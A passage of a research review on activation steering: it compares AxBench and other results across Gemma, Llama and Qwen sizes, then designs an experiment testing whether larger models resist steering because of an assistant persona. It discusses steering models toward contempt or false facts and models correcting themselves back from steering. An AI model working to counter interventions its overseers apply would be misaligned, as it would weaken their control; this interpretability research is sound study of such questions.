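*Look Before You Steer* covers only adding a feature's direction. *AxBench* also includes clamping, at the same two sizes of Gemma 2. Its researchers steered the models towards 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three things: how well it included the concept (C), how well it followed the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

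score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. For each concept, the researchers chose the best of 14 strengths on half the instructions and tested it on the other half. They used two layers in each model, and the depths match fairly well across the models.

| Method | 2B, 38% depth | 9B, 48% depth | 2B, 77% depth | 9B, 74% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.731 | 1.072 |
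| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.509 | 0.401 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.178 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, added | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.151 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, clamped | 0.063 | 0.126 | 0.061 | 0.120 |

ReFT-r1 is a steering method that trains a direction both to detect a concept and to make the model write about it.

Adding a mean-difference vector worked slightly better in the larger model at the earlier layers and slightly worse at the later layers. Clamping was the weakest method in every case, but its score roughly doubled in the larger model. Scores on one benchmark can therefore rise, fall or stay the same as model size increases, depending on the method and the layer.

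Whether steering appears to decline also depends on what it is compared with. At the earlier layers, ReFT-r1 scored the same in both models, but that score was 91% of the prompting score in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one, because prompts worked much better in the larger model. Someone choosing between steering and prompting would therefore see a decline.

These scores are weak evidence about whether a persona resists steering, because the concept labels tend to describe particular words or kinds of text, which an assistant has no reason to avoid.

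The improvement in clamping may not come from model size either. The researchers steered the instruction-tuned version of the smaller model using SAEs trained on its base version. For the larger model, they had SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version. Clamping requires the SAE to measure a feature's current value before changing it, so a poor match between SAE and model would probably harm clamping more than adding.

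In an attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude with the Eiffel Tower, using Llama 3.1 8B, clamping one Eiffel Tower feature brought the tower into more answers than adding the feature's direction did, without making the text less fluent or less responsive to the request. A good strength was hard to find because the usable range was narrow, around half the norm of the residual stream, and the best value varied between prompts. On AxBench's scale, adding the direction scored 0.44 at the chosen strength, while a prompt telling the model to mention the tower scored 1.67.

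The opposite results could come from the model or the concept, since the Eiffel Tower experiment had only one of each. They could also come from how AxBench defines clamping. Its printed formula subtracts the SAE's raw reading of the feature without first setting negative readings to zero. If the reading is −20 and the target value is 5, the formula adds 25 units of the feature's direction instead of 5. That could help explain why clamping to low values disturbed the models about as much as clamping to high ones, which the AxBench researchers call odd. Their code may differ from the formula, though.

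One suggested advantage of clamping is that it overrides other features that suppress the steered one. But in a standard SAE, a feature's value can't fall below zero, so clamping it to 5 never raises it by more than adding 5 would. Clamping may instead help because it adds less when the model is already writing about the steered concept, which avoids steering too strongly. If later layers correct for steering more in larger models, both clamping and adding should become less effective as models grow.

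No study seems to compare clamping across a full range of model sizes, though AxBench comes closest with two. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to AxBench that also uses clamping, argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. If so, the low scores in the table understate what clamping can do.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compares models that are further apart in size, using one method of steering SAE features. Steering lowered accuracy from 66% to 46% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 87% to 73% in a 70-billion-parameter one. Coherence also fell less in the larger model, and Hao and colleagues found the same in Llama 3. These smaller losses could mean that larger models tolerate steering better, but they don't show that larger models are easier to steer, because a vector that hardly affects a model also does it little damage.

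### Differences between model families

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested a much broader set of up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They studied function vectors and task vectors, which replace worked examples in a prompt. A researcher records activations while the model processes several examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, then inserts them when the model is given a new word without examples. A function vector is the combined average output of selected attention heads, and it is added to the residual stream. A task vector replaces the residual stream at one layer.

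The measure was the share of its accuracy with five real examples that the model recovered. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached each of two recovery levels.

| Method | At least half the accuracy | At least 90% of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

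Tuning more than doubled the number of near-complete recoveries, which supports the view that calibration matters. The gain is probably overstated, because the researchers report the best of many settings as measured on the test items. Even with this advantage, function vectors failed to recover half the accuracy in about a quarter of the combinations.

The researchers found no pattern linking these failures to the number of layers, model width or other design features. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, so there was no sign that they work less well in larger models. Instruction tuning improved function vectors on average but made task vectors worse, so its effect also depends on the method.

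Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, which is designed to favour true answers by comparing a model's final predictions with those at an earlier layer. DoLa changes the output probabilities, not the activations, so it isn't activation steering, but it shows how badly a result from one model family can generalise. Its developers had reported results only for the first Llama models. In da Silva and colleagues' tests, it improved truthfulness scores in Llama 1 7B and Pythia 6.9B but did little for most of the other models, and on one measure it lowered the score of Qwen 2 72B from 0.63 to 0.46.

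None of these methods targets a character trait, so the results are not direct evidence about the assistant persona. They do show that comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another can be very misleading.

### Side effects at two sizes

A method that produces the target behaviour may also damage the rest of the answer. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They rated how clearly the target concept appeared, from 0 to 2, and combined eleven measures of side effects in areas such as fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

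In both models, stronger steering generally caused more damage. No activation steering method expressed the concept more clearly than the best prompting method without also doing more damage. Methods that train the intervention tended to balance clear expression against damage better than methods that compute a direction from average activations.

Most of the comparisons between the two sizes have the same problem as the SAE features, because every method that steers at a single layer used layer 20 in both models. A-PSR avoids this by steering at all layers. It learns a direction and adjusts the strength at each token. Its effect and the damage it caused were similar in the two sizes. At its best overall setting, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with combined damage of 0.11 and 0.12.

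Yang and colleagues also tested the methods on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the smaller model, the target concept often appeared about as clearly as in English, but with 11 of 13 methods the answers lost more of their relevance to the request than they did in English.

Steering towards one behaviour can change others in ways that are hard to guess. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports widespread side effects across 67 behaviours in three models. These were often asymmetric, so steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. A vector for cruelty may therefore also change how honest or concise the model is, and a weak effect on cruelty isn't necessarily caused by resistance to cruelty itself.

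### Whether better methods remove a decline or postpone it

Suppose the effect of steering halves with every tenfold increase in model size. A new method that doubles the effect in every model would offset one tenfold increase, but the effect would still halve with each one. To remove the decline, a method would have to increase the effect by a larger factor in larger models.

Better methods could make steering work better in larger models if the decline comes from poor vectors or badly chosen settings. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduces RePS, which trains an intervention on preferences between answers, both to bring out a concept and to suppress it. RePS beat two earlier training methods at all four sizes of Gemma tested and considerably narrowed the gap with prompting. At suppressing concepts, it did better than the earlier methods in the larger Gemma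 3 models. The similar results for A-PSR at two sizes also suggest that better methods could help.

Steering at every layer might remedy dilution, although it didn't remove the smaller model's advantage in Deshpande and colleagues' experiments. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes another method of this kind, tested on models up to Llama 3.3 70B.

Some evidence suggests that improvements to steering methods help larger models less. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), a better way of choosing SAE features improved steering in all three models tested, raising the score of Qwen 2.5 3B from 0.171 to 0.399. The relative gain was largest in Gemma 2 2B and smallest in Gemma 2 9B, which the researchers take as a sign of diminishing returns. But a model that starts with a higher score will show a smaller percentage gain from the same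 absolute improvement, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

ReFT-r1 is a clearer example of a method that steers better but still scores lower in the larger model. At the later layers in AxBench, its score was more than twice the mean-difference vector's in both models. Yet it fell by 21% from the smaller model to the larger one, compared with 11% for the mean-difference vector. At the earlier layers, neither method's score fell, so the decline may have more to do with the choice of layer than with model size.

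There is fairly good evidence that better methods work in larger models, but it doesn't show that they prevent steering from weakening with size. Showing that would require a set of models in which a simple method clearly weakens with size and a better method doesn't. Nobody seems to have run such a comparison by, for example, repeating the Llama 2 refusal experiment with a trained vector.

If a trained vector made a large model cruel, that would show the model can be steered towards cruelty, but the assistant persona could still be the reason the simple vector failed. Training can produce any intervention that yields the target text, and that intervention may get around whatever was weakening the simple vector.

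## Experiments at several model sizes that would separate the explanations

Published results conflict partly because each study changed only one or two things, such as model size or steering target. An experiment that varied model size, training stage, steering target and layer could show whether steering works less well in larger models and which explanation fits. Nobody seems to have run one, but open models now make most of the work possible.

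### The models and the steering vectors

The experiment needs a family of models that one developer trained in much the same way at five or more sizes, with a base and an instruction-tuned version of each. Google's Gemma 3 fits best, with both versions at 0.27, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, a range of about 6.6 doublings. Earlier experiments also found that its larger models were harder to steer towards a false answer but easier to steer towards a different software tool. Testing both targets with one method would show whether the choice of target explains these opposite results.

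Researchers would build new steering vectors for each model from the same pairs of texts. Like Wu and colleagues, they would choose the layer and strength using one set of targets and measure the effect on another. They would also state the strength as a fraction of the residual stream's length. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that activation lengths can vary by multiple orders of magnitude between layers and between places within a layer.

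A few tokens, often the first in a text, have activations far longer than the others. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) mentions filtering out such outliers, which appeared most often in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B. Including them inflates the stream's average length, so a steering vector set to 0.2 of that average pushes harder than intended, by an amount that differs between models. Using the median length over ordinary tokens avoids this.

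Steering vectors scaled to the same fraction of the residual stream's length may still disturb two models by different amounts, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Random vectors can serve as a reference. Billa added random vectors 1% as long as the stream and measured how much the output changed. If larger models respond less to both random vectors and a cruelty vector, the cause is probably not specific to the persona.

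### Four kinds of target

| Kind of target | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed to the persona | Contempt for the user | Resistance from the persona |
| In line with the persona | Patience with the user | Whether steering towards the persona escapes the decline |
| Unrelated to the persona | Paris or Rome as an example of a capital | A general decline |
| False fact | A caracara is an owl | Redundant recall of the true answer |

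The false facts should contradict something that even the smallest model can recall, or the larger models' wider recall will confound the comparison. Facts about invented people would serve as a control. If larger models are harder to steer only when the false fact contradicts one they can recall, redundant recall is a better explanation than a general tendency toward honesty.

All the targets need the same format. When Billa compared sets of prompts that differed in format and in the number of possible answers, a measure of how directly the model represents a concept hardly predicted how well steering worked (a rank correlation of 0.18). When each set had two possible answers, balanced groups and consistent templates, the correlation was at least 0.86 in all five models tested. Differences in format had hidden a strong relationship, and they could also hide an effect of the persona or make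 one appear where there is none.

Some suitable questions already exist. For each trait, Bigelow and colleagues used 1,000 questions about whether the model would make a given statement. "Yes" matched the trait for half of them, so a vector that only made the model say "yes" more often would not raise its score. Their traits include psychopathy, which conflicts with the persona, and an interest in music, which is largely unrelated to it.

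The unrelated targets should also be as abstract as the character traits. In Qwen3 8B, Wu and colleagues found an average effect of 20.4 for objects and 7.5 for abstract concepts. A weaker effect for contempt than for pianos could therefore be due to abstractness rather than resistance.

Steering with the same vector in both directions, from contempt to patience and from patience to contempt, keeps the vector's length and quality the same, so neither can explain why one direction works better.

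### Separating a stronger prior from a weaker push

For each model and target, researchers would measure the log-odds at several strengths and fit a straight line:

log-odds = b + a·c

Here c is the steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream's norm, b is the starting log-odds, and a is the shift in log-odds per unit of strength. The fit should use only strengths at which the log-odds rise steadily. The strength with the largest effect is a poor place to measure a, because the curve has already flattened there.

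Suppose steering at a strength of 0.1 raises the log-odds of both contempt and Paris by 2 in the smallest model. If it raises both by 1 in the largest, steering has become weaker in general. If it raises contempt by 1 and Paris by 2, something specific to contempt is weakening the effect. If it still raises both by 2, but the log-odds of contempt start at −8 instead of −4, the largest model has a stronger prior against contempt and steering is as strong as before.

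### Fixed text and free generation

A model can correct itself only while it is writing, so comparing fixed text with free generation would test whether self-correction makes larger models harder to steer. In the fixed-text test, the researcher supplies the whole answer and measures the probability the steered model assigns to a contemptuous sentence and to a patient one at the beginning, after 100 tokens and after 300. In the free-generation test, the same model writes its own answer with the same vector. If the larger models appear harder to steer only in free generation, the difference must come from how they respond to their own text. Running the prefix controls that McKenzie and colleagues used on Llama 3.3 70B at every size would show whether smaller models fail to detect off-topic text or detect it but fail to recover.

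Counting explicit restarts would miss a gradual return to the assistant's usual manner. Judges could instead rate how strongly each 50-word piece of an answer shows the steered behavior, scoring each piece separately and without knowing where in the answer it came from. If the ratings fell from beginning to end, that would show recovery even if the model never said it had made a mistake.

McKenzie and colleagues also used a repetition penalty, a setting that makes a model less likely to reuse words, to keep strong steering from producing endless repetition. The penalty could also make a model less likely to stay on the steered subject. It should be the same at every model size, and a second run without it would show how much it affects the results.

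Restarts are rare, so this part needs many answers. An 80% chance of distinguishing a restart rate of 1% from 4% requires about 420 answers per model, and the same chance of distinguishing 0.5% from 1% requires about 4,700. These figures are for independent answers. Answers to the same few dozen questions aren't fully independent, so the real requirement is higher.

### Steering at several depths

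Steering at 25, 50, 65 and 85% of the way through each model would test whether later layers weaken the vector. It would also distinguish dilution from cancellation, which have similar effects on the final answer.

If dilution is the only cause, the residual stream grows, but the steered and unsteered streams still differ by the steering vector's full length along its direction. If later layers cancel half of the vector, that difference falls by half. Measuring the difference after each layer distinguishes dilution from cancellation.

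Comparing the four kinds of target would then show whether any cancellation comes from general self-repair or from a pull towards the persona. Only self-repair should also shrink the difference for patience and Paris.

If steering at 85% depth didn't weaken as models got larger, that would do little to separate the explanations. The measurement explanation predicts this result, but so does every explanation that depends on later layers, because few layers remain after that depth.

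### Giving the model a different default persona

If the persona causes the resistance, changing the persona should change what the model resists. The easiest way to test this is to put examples of another character in the prompt. In the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, such examples change the log-odds but not the shift per unit of steering. A model prompted with 50 curt replies should therefore start further from patience but respond to a patience vector as strongly as before. If the response to the vector also weakens, and weakens more in larger models, the model is resisting changes to its current character through an effect that the formula leaves out.

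The researcher should use the same vector before and after changing the character. Bigelow and colleagues found that putting even one example before the questions used to build a vector abruptly changes its direction, and that the new vector has less effect at the same length. Rebuilding the vector under the new character could therefore weaken its effect, which could be mistaken for the model resisting steering.

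A character set by a prompt may be less settled than one set by training, so a stronger test would start from the base models and train two assistants at each size on the same questions. The two sets of answers would be equally accurate and safe, but one would be patient and the other curt. Under the persona hypothesis, each assistant should resist steering toward the other's style, and this resistance should grow with model size. If both assistants resist steering toward curtness, the resistance comes from something they share, such as their pretraining.

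### Filtering assistant text from pretraining

Changing the pretraining data would show where the resistance comes from. Researchers could train models of each size on three sets of text: ordinary web text, the same text without chatbot transcripts or discussion of AI, and a third set that also leaves out helpful experts and customer-service agents. They would replace the removed text so that the sets stay the same size, then give all the models the same post-training.

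If the assistant persona comes from text about AI, removing that text should weaken the resistance. If it comes from helpful human characters, the resistance should weaken only with the third set. If post-training creates the persona, all three versions should be equally resistant. Tice and colleagues have done part of this filtering, but at only one model size.

Removing so much dialogue could also make a model worse at conversation. Steering it toward the unrelated targets would test whether it had become easier to steer in general.

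### What each account predicts

The table gives the expected change as models grow, after steering strength is calibrated. "Redundancy" refers to redundant recall of known facts, and "measurement" means that the published decline comes from uncalibrated strengths or from the choice of score.

| Comparison | Persona | Dilution | Redundancy | Self-correction | Measurement | Accounts with the same prediction |
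|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of target | Decline for opposed targets | Decline for all | Decline for known facts | Decline where steering visibly spoils the answer | No decline | Persona and self-correction, for contempt |
| Starting log-odds (b) and shift (a) | Lower b, smaller a or both, for opposed targets | Smaller a | Smaller a for known facts | No change on fixed text | Same a, though b may differ | Persona and measurement if only b falls; persona and dilution if a falls |
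| Fixed text and free generation | Decline in both | Decline in both | Decline in both | Decline only in free generation | No decline | Persona, dilution and redundancy |
| Early and late layers | If a falls, more decline at early layers for opposed targets | More decline at early layers for all | More decline at early layers for known facts | No clear prediction | No decline at the best layer | Nearly all, at late layers |
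| Difference left along the vector | If a falls, shrinks for opposed targets | Stays the same | Shrinks for known facts | Stays the same on fixed text | Stays the same | Dilution, self-correction and measurement |
| Base and tuned versions | Decline mainly in tuned models, or in base models writing as an assistant | Decline in both | Decline in both | Probably mainly in tuned models | No decline | Persona and self-correction; dilution and redundancy |
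| New default persona | Resistance follows the new persona | No effect | No effect | No effect on off-topic steering | No effect | All except persona |
| Assistant text filtered out | Less resistance if pretraining is the source | No effect | No effect | No clear prediction | No effect | All that predict no effect, including a persona from post-training |

Most rows fit at least two explanations, so the experiment depends on combining rows. For example, if steering toward contempt produces a smaller shift in larger models, either the persona or dilution could explain it. If steering toward Paris produces the same shift at every size, that rules out dilution. If the resistance to contempt also changes when the default persona changes, the persona becomes the best explanation.

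The hardest explanations to separate are the measurement explanation and the one in which a persona only lowers the starting point, because both can be correct at once. The persona can lower the starting point while the choice of score makes that lower start look like weaker steering.

Several causes may operate at once, so the experiment should estimate how much of any decline is associated with each comparison.

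### How many targets and how many training runs

The audit by Wu and colleagues gives a starting point. Its 24 concepts produced an interval of ±0.42 around the slope per doubling in size. An interval of this kind narrows with the square root of the number of concepts, so halving it takes four times as many:

24 × (0.42 / 0.21)² = 96

That is 96 targets for each of the four kinds, or 384 altogether. The difference between two kinds has a wider interval, because each contributes its own error:

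√(0.21² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.30

These numbers assume that character traits vary about as much as the audit's concepts did, which a small pilot could check.

Testing more target concepts doesn't reduce the uncertainty from differences between training runs. Treating the five Qwen3 models as the sample gives an interval of about ±4.0 per doubling, nearly ten times as wide. By a rough calculation, going from 24 to 96 concepts would narrow it by about 1%, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from how far the five models scatter around the fitted line.

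Gemma 3 covers a wider range of sizes, which would reduce the interval to about ±2.7 if its models scattered as much as Qwen3's. Narrowing it much further would require training several models at each size. Seven runs at each of the five Qwen3 sizes (35 models in total) would give an interval of about ±1, and about 35 runs at each size would give ±0.42. These run counts could be too high, since some of the scatter among Qwen3 models may come from differences in data and training methods rather than random variation. No open family has close to seven runs per size at large sizes.

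Comparing targets within each model is a cheaper remedy. If a training run happens to produce a model that is hard to steer in general, contempt and Paris should both suffer, and subtracting one from the other removes most of the problem. How much it helps depends on the correlation r between the two targets' deviations from their trends:

interval for the difference = interval for one target × √(2(1 − r))

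Subtracting would narrow Gemma 3's interval from ±2.7 to ±1.2 if the correlation were 0.9, but would widen it if the correlation were below 0.5. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation, so the pilot should measure it before anyone commits to 384 targets.

### Models and SAEs available in 2026

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Versions | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.27, 1, 4, 12, 27 | Base and tuned | Main experiment |
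| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 | Base and tuned | Repeating it in another family |
| Pythia | 0.16, 0.41, 1, 2.8, 6.9 | Base only | Comparing sizes trained on the same data |
| OLMo 3 | 7, 32 | Saved versions from several stages of training | Finding the stage at which resistance appears |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70, 405 | Base and tuned | Extending the comparison to larger models |

Researchers can carry out most of the design without SAEs by building steering vectors from contrasting texts. SAEs would also let them test feature clamping and see which features become active when a model resists steering.

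Gemma 3 has by far the best collection of SAEs for that purpose. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of all five sizes, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. They made each SAE for a tuned model by training the base model's SAE further on the tuned model's own replies to users. A researcher could therefore compare the two SAEs directly and clamp what is probably the same feature before and after instruction tuning. The release has a wider choice of SAEs at the four depths used in the steering test. Some of these differ only in their random starting point, so comparing them would show how much a result depends on the SAE.

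Comparing SAEs across sizes is harder. The standard Gemma collection has the same numbers of features at every model size, but larger models have wider residual streams, so their SAEs may be coarser. SAE error also needs careful measurement. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one SAE for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B left 24% of the variance unexplained overall, but 30% when only ordinary content was counted. At an earlier layer, the two figures were 23% and 24%. A difference in clamping results between two models could come from differences in SAE quality.

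The other collections have larger gaps. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, but six are base models and the seventh is a tuned model without a matching base SAE. *REINS-SAE* adds the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base model. Neither collection for newer families supports a comparison across sizes, because *gemma-loupe* covers only one size of Gemma 4 and *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers only one size of Qwen3.8, using only programming text.

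Gemma 3 also stops at 27 billion parameters, well below the 70-billion-parameter model in which McKenzie and colleagues saw restarts. Llama 3.1 includes much larger models, but it has only three sizes, so it can extend a trend found elsewhere but not establish one.

University groups could probably run the steering tests, prompt the personas and train the patient and curt assistants, at least at the smaller sizes. They could also try filtered pretraining at a few billion parameters. Probably only the large AI companies could repeat pretraining several times at 70 billion parameters or more, with and without assistant text. Those companies also know the sizes of their unreleased models and exactly how the models' training differed, so they could run the same comparisons on the most capable models.
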